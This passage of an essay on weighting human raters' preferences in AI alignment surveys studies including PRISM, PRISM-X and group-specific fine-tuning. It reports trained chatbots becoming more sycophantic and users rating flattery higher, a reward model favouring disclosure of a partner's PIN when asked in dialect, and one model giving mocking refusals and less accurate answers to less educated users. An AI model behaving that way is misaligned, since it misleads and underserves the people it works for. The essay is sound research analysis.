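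A general floor protects whoever the system serves badly, including people whose lives are going well. For example, if the appeal were worth 5 to each member of group D instead of 2, the system would give it every time without any floor, so group D would get no extra weight. Group A would then be at −0.5, and a general floor of −0.25 would give extra weight to group A.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on real disagreements using Community Alignment, a public dataset of choices between AI responses by people in five countries. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters over 15 features of the responses, then calculated how well models built on those features would serve each person under different objectives. They did not train a chat system. Some people did worse than a coin toss under the objective with the highest average welfare, and the same was true of ordinary pooled training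 and of a lottery among raters. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level.

Average welfare fell as the floor rose. The paper plots this drop but gives no figure for it. On the same data, the lottery's average was 26% below the highest achievable. A few people whose floors were binding accounted for the drop caused by the floors, and removing any one of them from the data would have left everyone else better off.

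These people had preferences that were hard to accommodate, but they were not necessarily disadvantaged in life. The same framework can instead reduce a person's weight relative to other people's, if a developer limits how much everyone else may lose by accommodating that person.

The guarantee covers welfare as the researchers estimated it from about 57 comparisons per person. These estimates correctly predicted 74.5% of the choices the researchers had held back. Estimates of how much each person's participation harms or benefits others were less reliable. When the researchers randomly split each person's comparisons in half, the estimates from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.39.

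Some floors do have an advantage over the Nash and egalitarian objectives because they need no common scale. Adding a constant to all of a person's rewards does not change her gain over a coin toss, and multiplying them by ten does not change whether that gain is above zero. A developer can therefore require that nobody do worse than a coin toss without knowing how one person's rewards compare with another's. The average that the system maximises while meeting the floor still depends on such comparisons.

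### Whom each method would help

To compare the methods, suppose again that 90% of group D and 60% of group A prefer the appeal, and that the system always gives it. Group D's wellbeing is 4 and group A's is 16. The developer has centred each group's rewards on zero. For the first row, the model gives both groups the same scores and predicts that 60% of raters will choose the appeal.

| Objective | What it measures | Group D | Group A | Who gets priority |
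|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Training loss | 0.55 | 0.67 | Group A |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Average learned reward | 1.10 | 0.20 | Group A |
| Nash | Average learned reward | 1.10 | 0.20 | Group A, by 5.4 to 1 |
| Floor of zero | Gain over a coin toss | 1.10 | 0.20 | Neither |
| Prioritarian, with a square root | Wellbeing | 4 | 16 | Group D, by 2 to 1 |

Group A gets priority in the first three rows because its raters care less about the difference between the answers, or choose less consistently. Group D is poor but likes the answer it gets, so these methods treat it as well-off.

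The methods will often do better in real cases. If a system serves disadvantaged people badly and their raters consistently choose something better, their learned reward will be low, and they will get the extra weight a prioritarian would want them to have. Whether that happens depends on how closely poor service from a chat system correlates with a hard life, which none of these experiments measured. Most of them used invented raters with tastes such as brevity, who are neither well off nor badly off.

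The formulas would work with better inputs. If a developer replaced the learned rewards with estimates of wellbeing that can be compared across users, the Nash objective would give priority to people whose lives are going badly. The developer would also have to apply the formula to individuals rather than to groups, because a group's average can hide its worst-off members.

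## What happened when models were trained or chosen on one group's ratings?

Most tests of the fairness methods used invented raters. A few studies have trained or chosen models using real people's ratings and checked what changes when the ratings come from one group.

### Separate models for separate groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five prompts with a chatbot's replies and rated every reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts concerned gender, and some came from collections of hostile or biased questions. The replies came from a small model without safety filtering. To get a range of views, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as an empathetic person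 or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

Black participants' odds of giving the same reply a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.44 times those of White participants. If White participants called a reply emotionally aware half the time, Black participants would do so about 59% of the time. The two groups' toxicity ratings did not differ detectably.

The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization to fine-tune seven open models on each group's ratings separately, with equal amounts of data from the two groups in each comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each reply either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness and gave it a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity.

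| Groups compared | How the groups had rated the original replies | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | Black participants saw more emotional awareness | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings |
| Liberal and conservative | Conservatives saw more emotional awareness | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings |
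| Female and male | Men saw less toxicity | Toxicity 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings |

A difference of 0.046 means GPT-4o-mini labeled about five more replies per hundred as emotionally aware. The effects appeared only on the quality the group had rated. For example, training on White participants' ratings of emotional awareness did not detectably change toxicity.

Training a model only on Black participants' ratings gives that group all the influence, so the table compares the two extremes of a voice weight. An ordinary weight would probably have a smaller effect. For example, a weight of 3 on Black raters in an evenly split pool would raise their share of the influence from 50% to 75%. If the score changes in proportion to influence, this would lower the emotional-awareness score by about 0.012. The estimate also rests on only 138 Black participants, who supplied at most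 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

### A lower score from GPT-4o-mini

Giving Black raters more influence makes a model worse by this measure. This shows that a group's judgments influence a model's behaviour through training, as the algebra of voice weights predicts, but it doesn't show that Black users would fare worse with the model.

Black participants saw emotional awareness in replies where White participants did not. If GPT-4o-mini scores replies more as the White participants did, a model trained on White participants' ratings will score higher for that reason alone. Ali and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement, but two experts cannot establish whether its standard suits Black users. Having Black participants rate both trained models' replies would test this, and the order might well reverse. Those ratings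 would still show only which replies people liked, and the study did not follow anyone who used the models.

In all three comparisons, the group that rated the original replies more favourably produced the model with the worse score. This is a little puzzling because Direct Preference Optimization learns from pairs in which one reply beats another, so a rater who adds a point to every rating supplies the same pairs. Leniency could still matter if the researchers sorted replies into accepted and rejected at a fixed point on the scale, because a lenient group would then accept weaker replies. The paper's description of the pairs doesn't make clear whether they did this. If leniency is the cause, part of the effect comes from how people use a rating scale rather than from what they want from a chatbot.

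Ali and colleagues attribute the shifts to basic differences in how groups judge harm and emotional quality. They recommend that developers regularly audit which groups dominate their data and how technical choices suppress minority views. They also conclude that inclusive approaches make models safer. That conclusion depends on a different experiment, which tested ways of handling disagreement among raters. It is hard to draw from the group comparisons, where the ratings of Black, conservative and male participants produced the worse models on the paper's own scores.

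### Keep the disagreement or take a vote?

In this experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings from all participants and varied only how they combined ratings of the same reply.

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rating picked at random | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

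Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers infer that disagreement between raters carries information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

Much of the gap may come from using three opinions instead of one, whoever holds them. Each reply had about three raters, who used a five-point scale. Three people can easily choose three different points, and the researchers broke such ties at random, so their majority vote must often have amounted to picking one rater at random. Majority voting and picking a random rater did almost equally well. Averaging also leaves a single label for each reply, but it draws on all the ratings, and it nearly matched keeping every rating.

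Either way, this is a good reason not to merge ratings by majority vote before training. It isn't evidence for or against counting one group's ratings more than another's, because every rater in the experiment had the same weight.

### Letting a sample choose for everyone

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would train models on feedback from different samples, such as 100 American men, and then measure how other people, such as American women, fare with each model. Kirk and colleagues considered the training beyond the scope of their paper, so they let samples of raters choose among 21 existing models instead.

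The data came from PRISM, the dataset that Sana and colleagues later reweighted. In late 2023, its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. For the experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew a sample of participants and picked the model with the highest average rating in that sample. They then assumed that a larger population had to use this model and calculated how that population had rated it.

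Small samples were more likely to pick a model that the US population rated poorly. Models picked by samples of 100 men were also worse for the population than those picked by representative samples of 100. Models picked by samples of 100 white people appeared to be better for the US population as a whole than those picked by representative samples, but worse for people who were not white.

Kirk and colleagues call these ratings welfare. If the ratings are literally welfare and the goal is the highest average, the all-white sample is the best choice. Anyone who objects to excluding non-white raters therefore needs a reason other than the average, such as priority for people whom the chosen model serves badly, or a right to be consulted.

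The experiment is more direct evidence for including non-white raters than for giving them compensatory weights. It compared samples with no non-white raters to samples with roughly their population share, and did not test a larger share. Raising a group's weight from 0 to 1 may help the group a great deal, but that doesn't imply that raising it from 1 to 3 would help further.

Kirk and colleagues also warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, for instance when they are short-sighted or lack information. They add that the samples were small, and that groups differed in what they talked about as well as in what they liked. A white sample might have picked a model that was good on the topics white participants raised. If so, fixing the problem for non-white users would require collecting more prompts on their topics rather than giving more weight to their ratings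 of the existing prompts.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. US participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Its share would have been lower if they had seen it beside all 20 rivals at once.

Sana and colleagues carried out the training half of the ideal experiment. Besides the weighted and panel versions described earlier, they trained a model on PRISM's representative US sample alone, and it also ranked above the model trained on the full pool. But they did not measure how any group of users fared with the models. They also turned the slider scores into pairs whenever two scores differed at all, so a one-point preference counted as much as a sixty-point one. This discarded most of what PRISM had recorded about how strong people's preferences were.

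### The same raters two years later

In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to try models trained on the ratings they had given two years before. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each participant talk with four chatbots built on Meta's Llama models, without telling them which was which. One was unmodified. Another was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and a third was also trained on the participant's own preferences. The fourth had no extra training, but its instructions included a description of the participant.

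| Chatbot | Favourite after the first reply | Rating out of 100, relative to the unmodified chatbot | Weekly price people would pay, relative to the unmodified chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

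A chatbot trained on ratings pooled from a varied group of people served individuals almost as well as one also trained on the individual's own ratings. After longer conversations, there was no detectable difference in how often each was ranked first. People evidently share many preferences, so a minority may get much of what it wants without extra weight on its ratings. But the main results are averages over all participants, which can rise even when a small group is worse off.

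The descriptions that did badly used demographic details such as age, gender and employment, and some also included a summary of the person's earlier ratings. Much of their disadvantage came from shorter replies. Length also explained much of the benefit of pooled training, because the trained chatbots wrote more and people tended to prefer longer replies.

Training also raised the chatbots' sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale and their tendency to act like a friend by 0.63. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with either trait. Among replies of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with about 2.3 more rating points. Kirk and colleagues cite other research suggesting that such traits can do harm over time, for example through emotional dependence, but their own experiment was too short to measure this.

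This is the closest real evidence for the reassurance case, in which group D's raters preferred a comforting answer that left their group worse off. A voice weight amplifies all the preferences in a group's ratings, including a preference for flattery. Nothing in PRISM-X indicates that disadvantaged people like flattery more than others do, but if they like it equally, giving their ratings extra weight would not make a model flatter less.

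### Equal training, unequal gains

Two groups that supply equal amounts of data may not benefit equally. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tuned four small models to each of 13 groups of Americans, including people on low, middle and high incomes. They used answers to Pew surveys in place of ratings. In each training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most popular answer, and the other reply argued for a different answer. Groups in the same comparison, such as the three income groups, got the same number of pairs.

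Training with Direct Preference Optimization made every group's model better at picking that group's most popular answers to new questions, but it widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups in every comparison. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Women gained about three times as much as men. Of the three income groups, the low-income models ended up matching their group best, though that difference could be due to chance. A developer therefore cannot tell from a group's weight how much better the model will represent it.

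Tuning models to one group only slightly reduced how often they picked other groups' favourite answers. On questions where groups had different favourites, the untrained models picked a given group's favourite 29.1% of the time, compared with 40.6% for models tuned to that group and 28.0% for models tuned to a different group. The tuning also changed sycophancy in ways that differed by group, although the test questions didn't indicate the user's background.

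Tuning a model to a culture can also fail to make it represent that culture's population better. *Population Fidelity* (2026), which measures how well models represent populations, examined models tuned to German and Mexican culture. Each tuning improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons within its target country.

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the weights themselves, but only when combining answers that a model generated for different demographic groups. They tried each group's weight, equal weights and inverse weights. Equal weights gave the best overall match to people's opinions, partly because the model made larger errors for the groups with more weight. If that also holds for raters, the best weight for a group depends partly on how accurately a model can learn its views, which has little to do with how badly off its members are.

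### How to test a voice weight directly

None of these studies varies the weight given to a disadvantaged group's ratings and then measures what happens to users from that group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) observes that fairness research has mostly examined models' outputs and rarely how training divides influence between groups.

Suppose researchers recruit 200 benefits claimants and 800 other people to compare responses to the same prompts. Several people from each group should judge each pair, since a weight can fade during training when each pair has only one rater. The researchers then train six models:

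| Model | Weight on claimants' comparisons | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 0 | Measures what claimants lose by being left out |
| Unweighted | 1 | Baseline |
| Moderate weight | 3 | Tests extra influence |
| Heavy weight | 10 | Tests whether more influence keeps helping |
| Random group | 1, with a weight of 10 on 200 raters picked at random | Separates the effect of claimants' judgments from the effect of uneven weights |
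| Trained on outcomes | None | Shows how much a model could do for claimants |

The random group is included because uneven weights make the data noisier. The effective number of raters is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each rater's weight. With a weight of 3 on the claimants, the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 754 equally weighted ones, and with a weight of 10, to only about 377. A model trained with heavy weights on claimants could therefore do badly even if their judgments were excellent.

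Everything else should be the same across the first five models, including the prompts, the response pairs and the number of passes through the data. Dividing the weighted loss in each batch by the batch's total weight, as Sana and colleagues do, would stop a larger weight from also producing larger training steps.

Before training the sixth model, researchers would need to give claimants different answers, follow them for some months and train a reward model to predict how each answer affects a person's wellbeing. For a prioritarian version, they would also need to know how well off each person was at the start.

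Researchers would then recruit new claimants who had not been raters and randomly assign each to use one of the six models. The main outcomes might be whether claimants appealed before the deadline, whether their payments resumed, and their income and distress three months later. Researchers should also ask them to rate the model, to see whether higher-rated models lead to better outcomes. They should follow up with other users in the same way, because a prioritarian objective counts those users' losses too.

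Such a trial would have to be large. In PRISM-X, one person could judge all four chatbots, but a claimant can appeal a decision only once, so each claimant could test only one model. Suppose 50% of claimants appeal in time with the unweighted model and 55% with a weighted one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,560 claimants per model, or over 9,000 in total. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people to assess 28 models, so evaluations on this scale are possible. But it sampled them by location, age, ethnicity and politics, and claimants would be harder to find.

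Using AI models to play the users or score the answers could build in the bias the trial is meant to detect, although it would be cheaper. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model on identical responses, changing only the demographic details in the prompt. The scores were systematically higher when the prompt referred to someone white or male. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that giving AI judges a demographic profile improved their match with groups whose views they already matched well, but worsened it for the rest. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played each participant in a parallel experiment. It got the overall order of the four chatbots right, but picked the participant's actual favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

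If claimants' outcomes improved as their weight rose, and raising the random group's weight had no such effect, the trial would show that extra influence can raise welfare. Comparing the improvement with that from the model trained on outcomes would show how much of the possible benefit the extra weight had captured. If claimants rated the weighted models more highly but missed just as many deadlines, they would have gained influence without gaining welfare. The researchers should also repeat the comparison on questions where claimants have little at stake and other users have a lot, as in the earlier tax refund example.

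## When do raters' choices track what is good for the group they are taken to represent?

Nobody has run such a trial yet, but research on raters gives some idea of how it might turn out. Giving claimants' comparisons extra weight can help claimants only if the raters resemble the claimants who use the system, judge which response would be better for those users, and can tell this from the text of the two responses.

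### Who does the rating

A benefits claimant who rates AI responses for pay has an internet connection, some free hours and enough confidence in her reading to judge text. The claimants closest to losing their homes may have none of these. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites research showing that language datasets and models disproportionately match Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

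A voice weight can't correct a skew within a group because it multiplies all of the group's comparisons equally. Suppose group D makes up 20% of raters and users, and a quarter of its members are in acute need but supply only 5% of its comparisons. Those members are 5% of all users. At a weight of 3, group D has 43% of the influence, but its members in acute need have only about 2%. Their share approaches 5% only when the weight is so high that people outside group D have almost no influence.

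People missing from rater pools are hard to recruit. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked disabled people in the United States and India to rate hostile online comments. They found raters for the English comments on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, but had to recruit raters for the Hindi versions through personal contacts, disability organisations and social media. They ended up with 130 American raters and 45 Indian raters.

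The two countries' ratings of how ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) a comment was had a correlation of only 0.55. Indian raters paid more attention to what the speaker intended and often wanted to educate him. If a developer pooled these raters as "disabled people" and gave each the same weight, the Americans would outnumber the Indians almost three to one, so a voice weight would mostly amplify an American view of disability.

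Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that working conditions also affect what raters choose, but they have no data on this yet. Suppose a rater picks the more careful response 80% of the time when rested and 50% of the time when exhausted. If she does two thirds of her work exhausted, the reward model learns from data in which she picks the careful response 60% of the time. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not average out the effect of exhaustion. Most public evidence of strain concerns workers who screen harmful content, not those who compare chat responses. But if disadvantaged raters do tend to work under worse conditions, a voice weight would amplify the effect of exhaustion on their choices along with their judgment.

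### How much does group membership reveal?

Members of the same group often disagree. Ali and colleagues, who trained models on different groups' ratings, measured agreement about toxicity within each group using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they rate at random. It was 0.44 for Black raters, 0.35 for White raters, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, and 0.38 for women and for men. Even Black raters, who agreed most, disagreed with one another 56% as much as they would have by chance.

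Low agreement within a group would matter less if its members agreed even less with outsiders. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Whose View of Safety?*, in which 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, rated how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. Black raters agreed with one another 12% more than they agreed with everyone else. The figure was almost 40% for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and about 4% for all raters in that age range, though the 4% difference could be due to chance. A developer who weights raters by one attribute at a time may therefore miss the groups whose members have most in common.

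The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps predict individual toxicity ratings. Their model had a separate component for each of 5,002 raters. Adding components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions. Assigning raters to groups at random worked about as well.

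That model had already learned from each rater's own ratings, so knowing her group may have added little. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested predictions for people whose ratings the model had never seen, in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use, on five tasks that included judging offensive comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. Adding a new rater's age, gender, race and education to the text made almost no difference. This test is closer to a developer's problem, because developers have no ratings from most users.

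These results do not rule out a benefit from voice weights, which depend only on differences between group averages. But if 60% of group D prefers a response, giving the group extra weight can work against the other 40%.

Groups' average ratings seem to differ most when the content concerns the group. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive text, allowing for differences between individual raters and between texts. In two of them, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, though some mattered in combination with particular content. In a third, women appeared to rate texts containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic.

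Other recent work also finds that raters' characteristics have small overall effects on their labels. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in whether raters called them sexist, and demographics and unexplained variation together accounted for the other 8%. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports an association of 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1, between raters' political ideology and their use of the label "hate speech". All these studies concern harmful text, and people may divide differently over advice. But if the same pattern holds for advice, a fixed group weight will have little effect on most comparisons and a large effect on a few.

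### Whose good does the question concern?

A claimant may know what would help other claimants but never get a chance to express it when rating. Ali and colleagues chose the prompts their participants saw and defined the qualities they rated. Paid raters likewise tend to judge responses to other people's questions by the developer's criteria. If the instructions favour short answers, a conscientious rater may reject a longer one that mentions the appeal deadline. Giving her choice extra weight then gives more weight to the developer's preference for short answers.

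A small change in the question can affect how much groups of raters differ. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. On the question about themselves, a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. On the question about others, the chance fell to 53%. The figure for women compared with men fell from 55% to 52%, so both differences shrank by more than half.

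*Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of similar ratings, suggests one reason. Raters imagined different "others", from the general public to particular communities. A standard comparison has raters choose the better response without specifying for whom it should be better. A developer who wants to learn what harms a group should therefore ask its members what harms them personally.

### Harms that affected people see

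The best evidence for giving some raters extra influence comes from ratings of insults and stereotypes. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues recount two early findings. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that white raters were more likely to label African American English as toxic. In 2022, Nitesh Goyal and colleagues found that LGBTQ raters tended to see more toxicity in homophobic content than other raters.

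Maurer and colleagues describe another 2022 study by Sap's group, in which raters who were more conservative rated anti-Black statements as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. A filter trained mainly on such ratings would let insults through and block harmless posts by the people insulted. Giving Black raters more influence would probably reduce both errors. Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2023) noted that in cases like this, the view of the group a statement targets may matter more than the majority's.

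In a newer test, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and looked for images that only one side would flag as unsafe. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else passed, while White raters passed 17 that everyone else flagged. Existing safety checks did worse on bias than on explicit or violent images. Raters trained in safety policy and two automatic classifiers all passed the same 307 of the 450, and each of these checks missed many images that the diverse raters considered harmful.

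The researchers chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the share of missed images would be lower in ordinary use. They also lacked demographic data on the policy raters, whose training may explain some of the difference. Still, this is good evidence that a group's members notice things that other raters miss. It also bears fairly directly on welfare, because the insulted person's reaction is a large part of the harm an insult does.

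AI stand-ins do not yet seem able to replace these raters. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small language model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would, its scores correlated with that group's real ratings at only about 0.23. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI explanations of ableism came across as "cold and condescending" and differed from disabled people's explanations in detail and moral framing.

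### Harms the text does not show

Other harms appear only after the conversation. A rater who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine can't tell when a confident answer gives the wrong one, and personal experience of illness may not help.

People can also like a response because of the feature that harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a chatbot that affirmed their actions or one that did not. Those who talked with the affirming chatbot were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

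The study measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships, and some of them may have been right not to apologise. But even if the affirming response does leave people worse off, raters in a standard comparison would still favour it. The results barely changed after adjusting for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, so there is no obvious group whose raters would choose the less flattering response.

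### What people have come to accept

A rater may also choose badly for herself because hardship has lowered her expectations. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that satisfying a preference is a poor measure of someone's welfare if she has it only because she had no better option.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He often cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Almost half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen took the widows' answers as a sign of how little they had learned to expect. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in southern India who had apparently felt no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them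 to see it as an injustice.

A claimant whom the benefits office has refused many times might likewise choose the spending plan because she thinks people like her never win appeals. If many of group D's raters believe the same, a voice weight gives more influence to choices made out of resignation. The problem could be worst in the groups that have suffered most, which also have the strongest claim to compensatory weights.

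Her choice may also be wise. She may know that appeals rarely succeed without a lawyer, while the developer may not. Her comparison looks the same whether she has given up or knows the odds, so a developer needs other evidence before dismissing it. The developer could tell raters how often appeals succeed, or offer them help with the paperwork, and see whether they change their minds.

In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues asked 498 speakers of African American English to answer hard questions about short videos, with suggestions from two AI assistants, one using their dialect and the other using standard American English. Participants relied more on the standard-English assistant, trusted it more and preferred it.

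This preference for standard English could come from a lifetime of hearing that it sounds more competent. But people also have good reasons to dislike a machine that imitates them, and Basoah and colleagues note that such imitation can come across as cultural appropriation. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans generally found AI-written African American English credible and wanted at least the option of using it. A person can want that option and still choose standard English, so the two findings are compatible, but neither shows whether hardship shaped the preference.

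### Failures that extra influence would not fix

Some reward model failures have little to do with whose preferences count. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) automatically translated 1,843 test comparisons, each with a known better response, into African American Language (also called African American English). All 17 reward models tested picked the better response less often after translation, by four percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

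In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in standard English, but it scored the answer "1234" higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Presumably, raters of every background would want the system to refuse in both cases. If raters agree, changing their relative weights doesn't change what the reward model should learn, and the model instead needs training on the dialect.

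A voice weight multiplies comparisons already in the data, so it can do little if almost none of them contain African American English. Speakers of the dialect do not add such comparisons when they compare responses written in standard English. Mire and colleagues think this shortage may partly explain the drop in accuracy. They also warn that more data may not fully solve the problem, because a model may absorb racial bias in its initial training that later training hides but does not remove.

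Extra influence could matter more for which dialect a system uses. All 17 reward models gave lower scores to responses machine-translated into dialect than to the standard-English originals, and they scored standard-English replies higher even when the user wrote in dialect. For texts written by people, six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher, and two showed no detectable difference.

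If some models penalise the dialect because raters looked down on it, giving its speakers more weight might remove the penalty. But if those speakers prefer standard English, as Basoah's participants did, giving them more weight would strengthen the penalty. Whether that would be bad for them depends on why they have that preference.

Users with weaker English face a similar mixture of problems. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open models. A one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, was generally associated with response quality 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 0.21 points.

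These figures are rough because the prompts only simulated the English of non-native speakers and an AI judge scored the responses. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with those of human raters. The models mostly avoided copying spelling and grammar mistakes from the prompts, but their responses tended to reflect a prompt's weak organisation and limited vocabulary. A claimant who asks for help with an appeal letter because her English is poor may therefore get a weaker letter, and may be unable to tell. If so, her comparisons would not reveal the problem, however much weight they had.

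Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested older models and found one failure that the affected users would notice and another that they probably wouldn't. MIT News reports that when Claude 3 Opus refused to answer people with little education, it used condescending or mocking language 43.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated people. Anyone refused this way would vote against the response. People with little education also got less accurate answers, which are much harder to vote against because someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer.

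Raters can't penalize even the mocking refusals if they never see them. The models reacted to descriptions of the user, so to catch them, raters with little education would have to compare responses that a model wrote for someone like them. Giving extra weight to their choices between responses to a standard set of prompts would not fix the problem.

### What if welfare is getting what one wants?

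A defender of voice weights might deny that people's choices can differ from what is good for them. Many economists assume the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. If that's right, it seems odd to ask whether people's choices track their good.

The objection is partly right about matters of taste. A user who likes short answers is usually better off getting them, and the developer has no better evidence of this than the choices of similar users. If a disadvantaged group wants a different tone or length from everyone else, giving its comparisons extra weight is likely to make the system better for its members by their own standards.

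But on this theory, a person's welfare depends on whether she gets what she wants for her life. A claimant who chooses the reassuring response and then loses her home is worse off by that standard, because she wanted to keep her home more than she wanted that response.

The theory also gives more importance to stronger preferences, but a comparison doesn't record how strong a preference is. Suppose a system follows a rater's choices on nine questions of style but goes against her on a tenth that affects her rent. She may reasonably feel that the system has failed her, even though it satisfied 90% of her recorded choices.

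Many of a rater's choices do not concern her own life. Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting her to recover. If she recovers and you never hear of it, your life has not gone better. A rater who picks the best answer to a stranger's question has a preference of this kind. Satisfying it may help the stranger, but it does not by itself make the rater or her group better off.

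### When extra weight is likely to protect

As in the earlier cases, extra weight on group D helps only if its raters choose the better of two responses more often than other raters do. This is most likely when:

- the raters have lived with the problem in question, and some of them are as badly off as the users most at risk;
- the prompts come from members of the group, in their own words, and the instructions ask raters what would be best for them;
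- the harm is visible in the text, or the developer tells raters what they need to know, such as the deadline for an appeal;
- other raters tend to overlook the harm, or would benefit from the response that causes it;
- the raters know what they could realistically get, so that they are not settling for less;
- the data contain enough comparisons of this kind, and at least one response in each pair avoids the harm.

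The last condition fails if both responses give the wrong dose. Raters then can't protect anyone by choosing between them, and the developer needs a more capable model or a medical expert.

Ratings of slurs, stereotypes and condescending refusals can meet all these conditions if the developer recruits the right people and shows them the right prompts. Ratings of wrong doses and of flattery with slow effects usually fail the third condition, because raters cannot see the harm and developers rarely have the information to show them. Whether ratings of benefits advice meet the conditions depends on how much the raters know about appeals.

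## Can extra influence be justified without showing that it improves welfare?

Citizens may vote without showing that voting makes them better off. A developer with no evidence about outcomes might likewise hold that benefits claimants are owed more say over a chat system. Whether this argument works depends on which role the developer wants raters to have, and Coyne distinguishes three.

### Three roles for a rater

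In the role that Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT's raters this way, writing that they were aligning the system to the researchers' own preferences. Designers can overrule these raters whenever they disagree with them. This role gives no reason for a compensatory weight. Disadvantaged raters might deserve more weight if they were good at predicting what the designers would say, but their disadvantage would not be the reason.

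In the evidence role, raters tell the developer something it does not already know. Sometimes the developer wants to know what a community thinks, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. It is then running a poll, and giving a group more weight than its population share makes the poll less accurate. Suppose group D is 12% of the population, and 90% of its members find the phrase offensive, compared with 40% of everyone else. The true figure for the whole population is 46%. Doubling group D's weight raises the estimate to 51%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that most people find the phrase offensive. At other times the question is factual, such as whether an answer would cause a claimant to miss a deadline. The developer should then give more weight to whoever is best placed to know, which may well be claimants.

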